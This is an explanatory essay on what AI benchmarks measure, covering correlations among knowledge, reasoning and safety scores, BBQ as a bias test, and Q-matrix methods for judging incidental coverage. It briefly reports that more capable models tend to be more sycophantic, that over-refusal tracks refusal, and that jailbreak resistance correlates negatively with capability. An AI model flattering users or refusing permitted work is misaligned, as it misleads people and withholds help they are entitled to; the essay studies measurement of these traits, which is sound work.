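Desai and colleagues tested this using answers to individual items. They related the chance of a correct answer to the gap between the model's level and the item's difficulty, with the same formula that Zhou and colleagues use for abilities and demands. They fitted this formula twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single level per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each. Separate levels should predict answers better if the two benchmarks measure different abilities. To compare the fits, they hid a fifth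 of the answers and measured the chance of telling a correct hidden answer from an incorrect one. On average, separate levels raised this chance by 0.011 when one benchmark was labelled knowledge and the other reasoning, but by 0.016 when both were labelled reasoning. So a reasoning benchmark had, if anything, slightly more in common with a knowledge benchmark than with another reasoning benchmark.

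Scores on these benchmarks don't separate knowing facts from drawing conclusions in these models, though the two may still be different abilities. A developer who reports a knowledge score and a reasoning score under separate headings may be reporting much the same information twice.

Refusal and over-refusal scores are worth reporting separately, but they may not reflect two separate traits. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to do worse on the over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Separate levels also helped more here than for any other pair of concepts, by 0.062. A single tendency could produce both results, since a model that refuses nearly everything will do well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests, and the formula with one shared level can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. When comparing privacy and unsafe-behaviour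 tests with capability tests, the researchers reversed the scores to deal with this, but they don't mention doing so for refusal and over-refusal.

### The effect of scoring format

Desai and colleagues first looked for format effects in bias benchmarks that report separate scores for gender and race. If the labels were right, gender scores from different benchmarks should resemble each other. But a gender score resembled the race score from its own benchmark far more closely. The average correlation was 0.72 higher for scores that shared a benchmark than for scores that shared a target group.

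Then they fitted a regression on all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to predict how closely each pair agrees. The two predictors were whether the pair shares a concept and whether it shares a format: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, or free answers marked by a language model. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for concept. When they reduced the formats to two, marked by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

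It's hard to know how much of this is due to format. In this set, a language model marks all but one of the refusal tests and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests, so two tests share a format almost exactly when both measure refusal or both measure capability. Since the scores hardly distinguish one capability concept from another, "format" could predict agreement well even if the method of marking had no effect. The three-way comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it also distinguishes formats within the reasoning tests, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio.

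SG-Bench, a refusal test, has one version in which the model writes a reply and another in which it chooses between two options. The multiple-choice version is the exception among the refusal tests, because it ranks models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the written refusal tests. Its correlation with questions from the American law school admission test is 0.50. Even so, giving each model a separate ability level for each of those two tests predicted its answers noticeably better than giving it one level for both, so the tests probably don't measure a single ability. Desai and colleagues also re-marked four benchmarks with a different language model and the results barely changed, so the format effect doesn't come from the use of one particular judge.

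A scoring rule can change what a test measures even when the answers stay the same. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One rule, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always says it is 70% sure, and another is right 95% of the time and always says 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so the more accurate model looks much better calibrated. On the exam benchmark MMLU, models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The other rule, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

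### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

If knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rank models alike, perhaps the same ability lies behind both. Factor analysis is the usual way to look for hidden abilities. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors, plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

$$\text{score} = \ell_1 f_1 + \ell_2 f_2 + \dots + \text{error}$$

The software estimates the factors (*f*) and their weights, called loadings (*ℓ*), from a table of models' scores. Researchers then name each factor after the tests that load most heavily on it. The names are therefore interpretations, much like the benchmarks' labels.

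*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. Three factors together explained 82% of the variation in scores, and the paper named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, which is some evidence that those two factors are distinct.

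But 29 models are very few for this method, and the fit was poor. One common index was 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second kind of factor analysis, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors, but it used the same models. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 were slightly below zero. Any task on which the two InstructGPT models did unusually well would tend to load on "reasoning", whatever ability the task required.

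Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine results from 12 capability benchmarks into one score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results among 26 chat models. They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore raise such safety scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

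Some other safety benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −0.31 for resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while tests of moral behaviour don't, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good; a test scored by coin flips would have one too.

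Kearns tried to separate size from ability, using scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks share and had the largest loading on 15 of them. Kearns then made two changes. One was to transform the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, since a score can't go above 100% and even a poor model gets some answers right by guessing. The other was to let each capability depend on the model's size:

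$$\text{capability}_k = w_k \log(\text{size}) + \text{remainder}_k$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* measures how strongly capability *k* grows with size, and the remainder covers everything else about the model. With both changes, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first loads most on simple tasks such as counting objects. The second covers logical fallacies but also sarcasm, and the third covers tasks that require tracking changes over several steps.

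Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because transforming the scores without including size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The change seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve. Including size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity, but all three factors still rise with size.

Kearns also tested whether the capabilities help predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new method had a smaller average error than a rival based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.64). All 19 tasks are multiple choice, so the results provide no evidence about format effects.

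### Is BBQ a test of bias?

BBQ supplied nearly all the bias questions on the Code of Practice map, but Burnell and colleagues found that it had a loading of about 1 on their reasoning factor, among the highest of any task. The two InstructGPT models could have caused this high loading, so Desai and colleagues tested the idea on their newer and larger sample.

BBQ gives two scores, one for accuracy and one for bias, and developers usually report accuracy. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't contain this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information.

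Desai and colleagues' relabelling test compares BBQ accuracy with both groups of benchmarks:

1. Rank the models by BBQ accuracy, by each reasoning benchmark and by each of the other bias benchmarks.
2. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the BBQ ranking and each of the others, and ignore any minus signs.
3. Average the correlations with the reasoning benchmarks, and separately those with the bias benchmarks.
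4. Subtract the bias average from the reasoning average. A positive result favours "reasoning", and a negative one favours "bias".
5. Repeat this 5,000 times with model families drawn at random from the sample, so that some appear several times and others not at all. This shows how much the result depends on which families happened to be included.

If the two averages were 0.45 and 0.30, for example, the statistic would be 0.15. The researchers got 0.15 for BBQ accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. They ignore minus signs because a strong negative relation also shows that two tests have something in common.

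The test sometimes supports a benchmark's existing label. For OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, the statistic was between −0.62 and −0.52 against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so it clearly belongs with the other over-refusal tests rather than in any of those three categories. The comparison left out refusal, which would have been a harder test.

DecodingTrust-Fair, the test about incomes, was closer to knowledge than to bias, with a statistic of 0.14. A model that has learned how income differs between groups may reproduce those differences in its predictions and score worse as a result. This result is weaker evidence than the one for BBQ, because the researchers chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing strong correlations with knowledge in the same data, whereas their hypothesis about BBQ came from an earlier study.

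Scores on the bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so almost any test that depends on general ability would be closer to the reasoning group. "Reasoning" is probably too specific a replacement for BBQ's bias label, since the scores don't separate reasoning from knowledge. It is safer to conclude that BBQ accuracy reflects how capable a model is more than it reflects whatever the other bias tests share.

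Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, like the one about the gym. The other half add the missing information, so the model only has to find the answer in the passage. Ren and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately and found a correlation with general capability of 0.77 for the questions with full information and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. Desai and colleagues averaged the two kinds, so the link with reasoning may come mostly from the questions that the designers included for comparison, rather than from the difficulty of noticing that Maria and John's passage has no answer. Running the relabelling test on each half would settle this, and a developer can avoid the problem by reporting the halves separately, along with the bias score.

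Model release reports now often give BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found no other bias benchmark in the reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only one other in the report for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of the first two reports would have learned very little about bias.

### Why tests can agree or disagree for other reasons

Two different capabilities can correlate just because both grow with a model's size and training, and the open models in Desai and colleagues' sample range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Kearns gives a rough idea of the effect of size, since the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size predicts. Differences in the quality and amount of training could account for some of the remaining correlation.

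Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove a general factor of this kind from their comparisons between concepts. They suggest that future researchers subtract the first principal component from every benchmark and correlate what is left. The standard formula for a correlation between tests *x* and *y* with general ability *g* held constant shows why this could matter:

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

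Suppose every test correlates 0.9 with general ability. If two reasoning tests correlate 0.85 with each other, their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19 ≈ 0.21. If a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate 0.81, their partial correlation is zero. The two reasoning tests therefore share something beyond general ability, even though the original correlations differ by only 0.04.

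However, this objection may not justify the knowledge and reasoning labels. On average, tests of the same capability correlated practically as strongly as tests of different capabilities, so removing a general factor would separate the two averages only if some tests depend on it more than others. That may well be the case, so the analysis is worth running. For BBQ, removing the factor might show that "reasoning" was the wrong new label, but it wouldn't support the old label, bias. If BBQ accuracy depended only on general ability, it would still be a poor measure of bias.

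A low correlation can mislead too. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs such as heart rate and breathing. The signs don't need to rise and fall together, because the score summarises different things that matter for the baby's health rather than measuring one hidden quality five times. Desai and colleagues use this example to explain why weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't show that they are badly built. Privacy may be similar. One of their privacy tests compares a model's judgements of what information is sensitive with people's, and another counts how often the model reveals email addresses. Both are reasonable things to test, but a model could easily do well on only one.

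Under this defence, "privacy" is a collection of separate parts, so a score on one part doesn't measure the whole. A developer who reports a single privacy benchmark therefore needs to name the part it tests. A designer who adds the parts together also has to justify which parts they chose and how they weighted them, because the correlations no longer support those decisions.

Results like these also depend on which models are in the sample. Kearns gives several reasons to doubt that language models form a stable population as people do. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and the available models change quickly. A factor that separates the models of 2023 may mean little for those of 2026, as the two InstructGPT models illustrate. The choice of tasks matters too. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that adding other kinds of task could change their factors,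 and that HELM may measure only three abilities because of the tasks its designers included.

Desai and colleagues respond by dividing their models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and repeating the analysis on each group.

| Result | All 53 models | Earlier 27 | Later 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within capability concepts, minus agreement within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
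| Agreement within capability concepts, minus agreement between them | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Relabelling BBQ accuracy as reasoning | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Relabelling OR-Bench as a capability (closest concept) | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

Eight of their nine main results hold in both halves. The exception is OR-Bench, where the statistic stays clearly negative but its confidence interval includes zero in the smaller samples. This is good evidence that older models aren't responsible for the findings, but weaker evidence that the findings will hold in the future, since the sample leaves out the leading models of late 2026.

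ADeLe's scales avoid part of this problem because an item's demand level doesn't change when new models appear, but they again require trust in whoever rated the items. For correlations, the only remedy is to repeat the work. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing time on H200 chips to collect their data, but they have released every model's answers, so the designer of a new bias benchmark could run it on some of the same models and check before publication whether it ranks them as other bias tests do or as an exam does.

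## When should an incidental or indirect link count as coverage?

Reviewers can agree on everything an item requires and still disagree about what it covers. For example, one item has a system repair an online shop's faulty login page. The system normally has to find the flaw first, but it is scored only on the repair. A strict reviewer lists this item only under repairing software. An inclusive reviewer also lists it under finding security flaws. A reviewer who uses graded counting lists both and labels the second link as incidental.

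### The case for each way of counting

Strict counting includes only the capabilities a benchmark was designed to measure. Designers choose items and write scoring rules for those capabilities, and they rarely check how well either works for others. Strict counting also excludes accidental matches, such as the MMLU exam questions that one coverage map counted as tests of hallucination.

However, strict counting relies on the designer's intentions, which may not match what the scores measure. BBQ targets bias, for example, but its accuracy scores behave more like exam scores. Strict counting also discards evidence. A system that has repaired a hundred login pages, each with a different flaw, has given good evidence of its ability to find flaws, even if nobody designed the test to measure that.

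Inclusive counting treats a capability as covered if an item requires it. The main argument for it is that real work combines capabilities, so a test that resembles real work will too. When Zhou and colleagues estimated models' abilities, they found that almost no items require only one capability.

If general prerequisites counted as coverage, the row for reading would include nearly everything, so even inclusive reviewers have to exclude some links. In *Bench-2-CoP*, the study behind the Code of Practice map, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) told their labelling model to leave out general prerequisites. Under their instructions, a request to write Python code for analysing data counts as tool use but not as offensive hacking, even though hackers also write code.

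Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they gave benchmarks credit for indirect and incidental links, and argue that this makes their findings about gaps conservative. They are right about the capabilities for which they found no questions. If no questions count as covering evasion of human oversight under a generous rule, none will under a stricter one. But the same generosity makes their findings of coverage less trustworthy. The cautious choice is therefore an inclusive count for claims that a capability is untested and a strict count for claims that it is tested. A graded count lets readers check both kinds of claim.

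### A graded rule in practice

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) used a graded rule to map research on language models. Its scheme divides 14 domains, such as perception and moral reasoning, into 91 subskills. Three language models labelled 15,934 papers from four AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and a fourth settled the harder disagreements.

A paper gets a "strong" label for a domain if the capability is a central object of study and the paper backs this up, for instance with a dedicated benchmark or experiment. It gets a "weak" label if the capability appears only indirectly, perhaps as a supporting ability or as part of the task's context. Ties between the two go to "weak". Matching words alone isn't enough for either label. Engineers also use "attention" and "memory" for parts of a computer system, so a paper on reducing a model's memory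 use on a chip shouldn't count as a study of remembering.

| Domain | Strong | Weak only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1,954 | 4,546 | 6,500 |
| Language: literal meaning | 3,551 | 2,764 | 6,315 |
| Reasoning | 3,388 | 1,126 | 4,514 |
| Planning and decision-making | 2,149 | 1,302 | 3,451 |
| Language: meaning in context | 560 | 2,192 | 2,752 |
| Theory of mind | 114 | 25 | 139 |

Perception comes fourth if we count only strong labels and first if we count both kinds. Including the second kind more than triples its total but raises the total for reasoning by only a third. Perception probably gains more because Fang and colleagues define it to include picking out structure in text, which almost any language task involves.

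Counting weak labels makes a large difference to which domain looks best covered, but very little to which ones look neglected. Six domains, including emotion, creativity and moral reasoning, have strong labels in fewer than 2% of papers. Only one of them, social reasoning, passes 2% when weak labels are added, reaching 2.3%.

These are counts of research papers, not test items. A paper can earn a strong label by analysing how a model works internally, without adding any questions to a benchmark. The weak label also mixes abilities that a task requires with subjects that only form its setting. Anyone who adapts the rule to test items should separate the two, because they support different conclusions. Two experts who checked 50 papers agreed fairly well on which domains applied (a kappa of 0.70), but that figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a link is strong or weak.

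### What a pass and a failure show

Educational testing has a way to work out how much an incidental link is worth. It starts from a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the idea to Tatsuoka's 1983 work and adds that experts have historically built these tables by hand, which takes a lot of time.

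The Q-matrix needs a companion model of how skills produce answers. The basic one is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks, and assumes that an item requires all of the skills marked 1. As *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) explains, the model allows for two kinds of exception. A slip is a wrong answer from someone who has all the required skills. A guess is a right answer from someone who lacks at least one, whether by luck or by some other method. If *s* and *g* are the chances of a slip and a guess on a particular item, then

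$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-s)^{\eta}\,g^{\,1-\eta}$$

where *η* is 1 if the test-taker has every required skill and 0 otherwise. The formula is a compact way of writing that the chance of passing is 1 − *s* in the first case and *g* in the second.

Suppose the login repair requires skill A, writing the repair, and skill B, finding the flaw. A system with both skills has a 0.10 chance of failing anyway (a slip). A system missing either skill has a 0.25 chance of passing anyway (a guess), including by replacing the whole page with a standard one. Before the test, we assume the system has a 50% chance of having each skill and that the two are independent.

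If the system has B, there is a 50% chance that it also has A, so its chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575. If it lacks B, its chance of passing is 0.25 whether or not it has A. Because we began with even odds on B, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(B \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.575}{0.575 + 0.25} \approx 0.70 \qquad P(B \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.425}{0.425 + 0.75} \approx 0.36$$

By comparison, an item that requires only B might ask the system to point to the faulty line of code. With the same slip and guess rates, the probability that the system has B is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78 after a pass and 0.10/(0.10 + 0.75) ≈ 0.12 after a failure.

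| Item | Chance of B after a pass | Chance of B after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Requires A and B | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Requires B alone | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Requires A and B, and we know the system has A | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Passing the repair is nearly as good a sign of B as passing the direct test. Failing it is a much weaker sign that B is missing, because the system may have found the flaw but failed to fix it.

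The last row shows how to fix this. If the system reliably writes such repairs when told where the flaw is, we know that it has A. A lack of A then can't explain a failure, so the repair becomes exactly as informative about B as the direct test. Fang and colleagues similarly recommend following a poor score on a complex capability with separate tests of the capabilities that support it.

An incidental link can help show that a capability is present, but it gives weak grounds for saying that it is absent.

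### Does this hold up with other numbers?

If the system fails hundreds of such repairs, we can be nearly certain that it doesn't have both skills. But it could still have only A, only B or neither, and the failures don't favour any of these, so the chance that it has B never falls below one in three, however many repairs it fails. If it instead passes about 90% of them, we can be nearly certain that it has B.

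The asymmetry between passes and failures as evidence also grows as tasks become more realistic. Suppose a long task requires capability B and three other skills, a system has a 50% chance of having each of the four, and a system that lacks any of them has only a 1% chance of passing. A pass raises the chance that the system has B from 50% to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 47%. Passing a demanding task can therefore be strong evidence that a system has a capability, even though failing it is almost no evidence that the capability is missing.

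The effect is reversed when an item is easy to pass without the capability. If the chance of a guess on the login repair is 0.50 instead of 0.25, a pass raises the chance of B only to 0.58 and a failure lowers it to 0.38, so the failure is slightly more informative than the pass. For a single item under these assumptions, a pass is more informative than a failure only if the chance of a guess is below about 0.37.

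The example also assumes that the two skills are unrelated, but many abilities of language models are correlated. If 80% of systems with B also have A, a failure lowers the chance of B to 0.23. The failure is then stronger evidence that the system lacks B, but that inference relies partly on what we know about other systems, and it would mislead us about a system with an unusual mix of skills.

Real language models seem to slip much more often than the one in the example. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. They estimated that, on average, a model with all the required skills had a 53% chance of success and a model that lacked at least one had a 15% chance. With those figures, passing an item that requires A and B still raises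 the chance of B to 0.69, but failing it lowers the chance only to 0.44. Even failing an item that requires B alone lowers the chance of B only to 0.36.

A slip rate of 47% suggests that the diagnostic model is too simple. Slips were much more common on harder problems, so treating a skill as either present or absent probably hides differences in how much of it the tested models have. Some of the problems may also require skills that the Q-matrix leaves out.

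### Why a few direct items help

So far we have assumed that somebody knows the chances of a slip and a guess. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from the results, along with the share of test-takers who have each skill. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, of the DINA model, proved that the results can determine all of these numbers only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

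1. Every skill has at least one item that requires it alone.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have the same pattern of 0s and 1s across the remaining items.

They illustrate the last condition with a test of ten items. One requires only A, one requires only B and the other eight require both. In a simulation with 100,000 test-takers, they found two sets of estimates that fit the results equally well. People who lack A guess the first item correctly 20% of the time in one set and 32% in the other. Testing more people wouldn't settle which set is right, but adding one more item that requires only B would meet the condition.

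A benchmark containing only login repairs fails the first condition, however many it includes. Adding a few direct tests of finding flaws would make the repairs much easier to interpret. Testing only systems that already have A would also help, because the repairs would then work as single-skill items for B.

### Indirect links need evidence of prediction

The case for counting an indirect link as coverage depends on whether the score predicts the capability. For example, people may use a quiz on dangerous knowledge to judge whether a system could help somebody cause harm.

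The reasoning about passes and failures reverses here, because the login repair requires the capability of interest, whereas the capability presumably requires the knowledge tested by the quiz. Suppose a system can give effective help only if it has that knowledge and can also guide a person through practical difficulties. If the chance of meeting each condition is 50%, independently of the other, the chance of meeting both is 25%. With a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.25, passing the quiz raises that chance only to 39%, while failing lowers it to 6%. A low score would therefore be fairly reassuring, but a high score would be much weaker evidence that the system can give effective help.

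But that reassurance holds only if the knowledge is necessary and the quiz measures it properly. A system with access to a search engine may be able to look up the answers. A system trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly even though it could answer them, so its score partly reflects a propensity to refuse. The quiz may also test textbook facts that don't matter in a laboratory.

To justify the link, researchers would need to compare quiz scores with a measure much closer to the harm, such as how much each of a range of systems helps people complete a harmless practical task with similar difficulties. More capable systems will probably do better on both the quiz and the task, so researchers would also need to check whether the quiz predicts this help better than a general ability score does. They would need to repeat the comparison as systems change, because a relation that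 holds among weak systems may disappear among strong ones.

If the prediction holds up, the quiz is useful for low-effort screening, and a map can list it in a column for predictors. The map still shouldn't count it as a test of the capability itself. Without evidence for the prediction, the map should describe the link as a hypothesis.

### Topical links should not count

When a benchmark item merely shares a subject with a capability, we have no reason to expect the score to reflect that capability. For example, a text-only model can attempt all the MMLU questions that Prandi and colleagues' map lists under processing several kinds of input. An item probably has only a topical link to a capability if systems known to lack the capability do as well on the item as other systems of similar general ability.

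A reviewer who finds that a topical item also requires the capability, or predicts it, should reclassify the link and cite the evidence.

### Criteria for counting an incidental link

These criteria are a synthesis of the arguments above, not an accepted standard.

1. **The item requires the capability.** Somebody has worked through the item and checked this, rather than judging by its subject.
2. **No other route leads to the answer.** If systems can replace the login page without looking for the flaw, the item needs changing, or someone has to check how each system passed.
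3. **The capability varies among the systems tested.** An item can't help to compare systems on their reading if they all read it perfectly.
4. **The score reflects the capability.** The tests of the login page must try the string of characters that let strangers in. Otherwise a page that still has the flaw can pass.
5. **Supporting capabilities are controlled.** The evaluator tests them separately, supplies them as tools or chooses systems that already have them.
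6. **There are enough items, over a range of difficulty.** One easy item can't show how far a capability extends.

The importance of each criterion depends on the claim. To show that a system has a capability, an evaluator needs items that require it and offer no way around it, and a score that reflects it. Showing that a system lacks the capability also requires controlling for the supporting capabilities. Variation matters for comparing systems, and the range of difficulty matters for saying how much of the capability they have.

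None of this depends on what the designer intended. A target link can fail the criteria, and an incidental one can meet them.

### Three real cases

In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a Q-matrix for 9,523 items from five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills that each item needs, and the researchers merged similar skills into 100 groups. They then estimated how well each of 3,811 language models had mastered each skill. Three people checked 780 of the labels. For 83.6% of these, a majority agreed that the item required the skill, so roughly one label in six fails the first criterion.

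One of the items, from BIG-bench Hard, is a problem about people who trade books. It is labelled with two skills, following a sequence of events and keeping track of traded objects. Models estimated to have both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% for models that could only follow events, 22% for those that could only track trades and 10% for those with neither skill. These figures don't quite fit DINA, which predicts the same success rate for the last three groups. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) describes DINA's assumption as restrictive and uses a generalised version, G-DINA, in which having only some of the skills can help.

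If we again assume even odds and unrelated skills, a pass raises the chance that a model can track trades to 0.69 and a failure lowers it to 0.40, which is close to the invented example. If we already know that the model can follow events, a pass still raises the chance to 0.69, but a failure lowers it to 0.28. The item should therefore count towards tracking trades. To use failures as evidence, an evaluator would first need to test whether the model can follow events, and would need more than one item.

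The next item, from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, is labeled with two skills, meeting a word count and adapting dialogue in Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill solved it 97% of the time, compared with 93% for models with both skills, 42% for models with only the Urdu skill, and 12% for models with neither. Arda and colleagues conclude that either skill is enough.

If so, a model can pass the item without the Urdu skill, and the item shouldn't count as coverage of Urdu. Among models that can meet a word count, passing it is no evidence of that skill. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which applies the same kind of method to financial questions, defines a 1 in the Q-matrix to mean that a correct answer requires the skill, and by that definition the entry for Urdu should be 0. The estimates of the Urdu skill may also be poor, since 36 of the 100 skills have fewer than ten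 items each, and that would be another reason not to count the item.

Arda and colleagues treat a skill as covered if a benchmark has at least one item for it. By this rule, MATH and IFEval together cover 87 of the 100 skills, and adding GPQA brings the total to 98. These totals are useful for spotting skills with no items, but they are very weak evidence of how well the benchmarks test the others.

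The last case is a MATH problem from the study by Liu, Xu and Gu, who labelled each problem from the text of its question and solution, then revised the labels using models' results. In this problem, the equations *x*² + *ax* + *b* = 0 and *ax*² + *bx* + 1 = 0 share a root, where *a* and *b* are real numbers, and the task is to find all possible values of *a* + *b*. The original label was complex numbers. The revision replaced it with two others, solving equations and the range of functions. Liu, Xu and Gu see this as a correction, because the solution doesn't involve explicit calculation with complex numbers.

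The solution suggests otherwise. Multiplying the first equation by *x* and subtracting the second shows that the common root *r* satisfies *r*³ = 1. If *r* = 1, then *a* + *b* = −1. Otherwise *r*² + *r* + 1 = 0, which has no real solutions and gives *a* = *b* = 1, so *a* + *b* = 2. A model that considers only real roots will therefore answer −1 and get no credit. It might still find 2 by noticing that the two equations are identical when *a* = *b* = 1, but it would have to accept that an equation with no real solutions has a root.

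So the item seems to require some understanding of complex numbers, even if it requires no arithmetic with them. The models' results show which problems the same models tend to solve, and that can differ from what a problem requires. A researcher could test whether the item requires this understanding by adding the word "real" before "root", which leaves −1 as the only answer. If models that failed the original solve the new version, complex roots were probably the obstacle, and the original label should stay.
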